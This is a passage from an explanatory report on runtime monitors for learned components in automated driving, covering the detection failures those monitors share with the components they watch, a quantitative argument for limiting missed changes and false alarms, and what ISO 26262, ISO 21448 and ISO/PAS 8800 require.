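Monitors can also share the component's faults. In the recordings that Xiong and colleagues used, between 11% and 21% of dangerous plans involved an object that the planner had not detected. When set to flag 10% of safe plans, the simpler version of their monitor caught a smaller share of these plans than of other dangerous plans for all four planners. Both versions caught few of them with UniAD, which passes only the objects it tracks to its later stages and so gives the monitor little information about anything else. In one simulated crash, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead and the monitor gave no alarm.

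Delseny and colleagues treat a monitor as a form of redundancy, and they distinguish kinds of redundancy by the faults each can withstand. Separate hardware, for example, protects against a failed processor, but a monitor that relied on UniAD's detections would still have failed to detect the bus. A monitor with its own sensor might have detected it.

### What a safety argument would need

A carmaker has to justify the claim that its system is safe enough, and "the network usually becomes uncertain in fog" is not sufficient for that. Suppose that changes of kind $k$ occur $\lambda_k$ times per hour. Let $m_k$ be the chance that the system misses such a change or reacts too late, and $h_k$ the chance that this causes a crash. Let $f$ be the number of false alarms per hour and $g$ the chance that a needless fallback causes a crash. The expected number of crashes per hour from these causes is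 then

$$R = \sum_k \lambda_k\, m_k\, h_k + f g.$$

Suppose a car enters fog once every 100 hours, and one in 100 missed changes leads to a crash. If the carmaker allows one such crash in ten million hours, the system may miss at most one fog encounter in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the carmaker would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. AUROC and FPR@95 cannot replace this evidence, because they measure performance on single inputs and not whether the alarm came in time.

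False alarms must also be limited, because each one triggers a needless fallback that could cause a crash. If a false alarm occurred every two seconds, at most one in 18 billion of these fallbacks could end in a crash for the system to stay within the same allowance of one crash in ten million hours.

A bound on missed changes holds only for a particular mix of changes. Suppose 95 of 100 changes in a test are fog and 5 are new traffic rules, and the detector catches all the fog and none of the rules. Its miss rate is 5%. If the carmaker then expands to new cities, where half the changes are new rules, the same detector's miss rate rises to 50%. To rely on the bound, the carmaker therefore has to specify where, when and how it collected its examples, and show that its cars will encounter a similar mix.

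This is hardest for unforeseen changes, because nobody can collect a sample of them in advance, but a record of past changes can indicate how often new kinds appear. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next change will be of a new kind as the share of recorded changes that are the only example of their kind. If a fleet has recorded 500 changes and 10 of them are the only example of their kind, the estimate is 2%. The method assumes that the future resembles the past, and it doesn't estimate how often the detector will miss new kinds of change or how dangerous they will be.

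A cautious carmaker could assume that the system misses every new kind of change, and limit the damage in other ways, such as by making the car drive slowly. The uncertainty signal might still help when such a change occurs, but the carmaker could not count that help in its safety argument.

### What the standards require

Three documents cover different parts of the safety of learned components in road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), deals with performance limitations and foreseeable misuse, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises. It covers, for example, a camera that works as built but cannot see in low sun. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and its models, and that engineers should use it together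 with the other two. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which the standards body publishes early to meet an urgent need.

Under ISO 21448, engineers reduce unsafe situations by searching for unknown dangerous scenarios and then making the known ones safe. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), which discusses the standard's preliminary 2019 version, argues that machine learning also needs quantitative requirements. A monitor could help with both steps by recording unfamiliar situations for engineers to study and triggering a fallback in known dangerous conditions.

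ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about learned components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving an AI system's safety requirements from sources such as the definition of its possible inputs, a safety analysis and weaknesses found during operation. The paper applies this process to a module that detects whether a car is inside its approved area. The process also includes continuous monitoring during operation to find new risks. A manufacturer could do some of this monitoring by studying data from its fleet, but that doesn't warn a particular car that it has just entered fog.

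*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor and describes how such a monitor could support compliance. Under ISO 26262, it would serve as a safety mechanism that detects a failure and moves the vehicle to a safe state. Under ISO/PAS 8800, its records would contribute to operational monitoring and later improvements. The description doesn't cover how many changes the monitor may miss.

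ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a permitted miss rate. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper reports that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over. A carmaker that wants to use uncertainty as the signal would therefore have to work out the permitted miss rate itself, then find enough real changes in context to test it.
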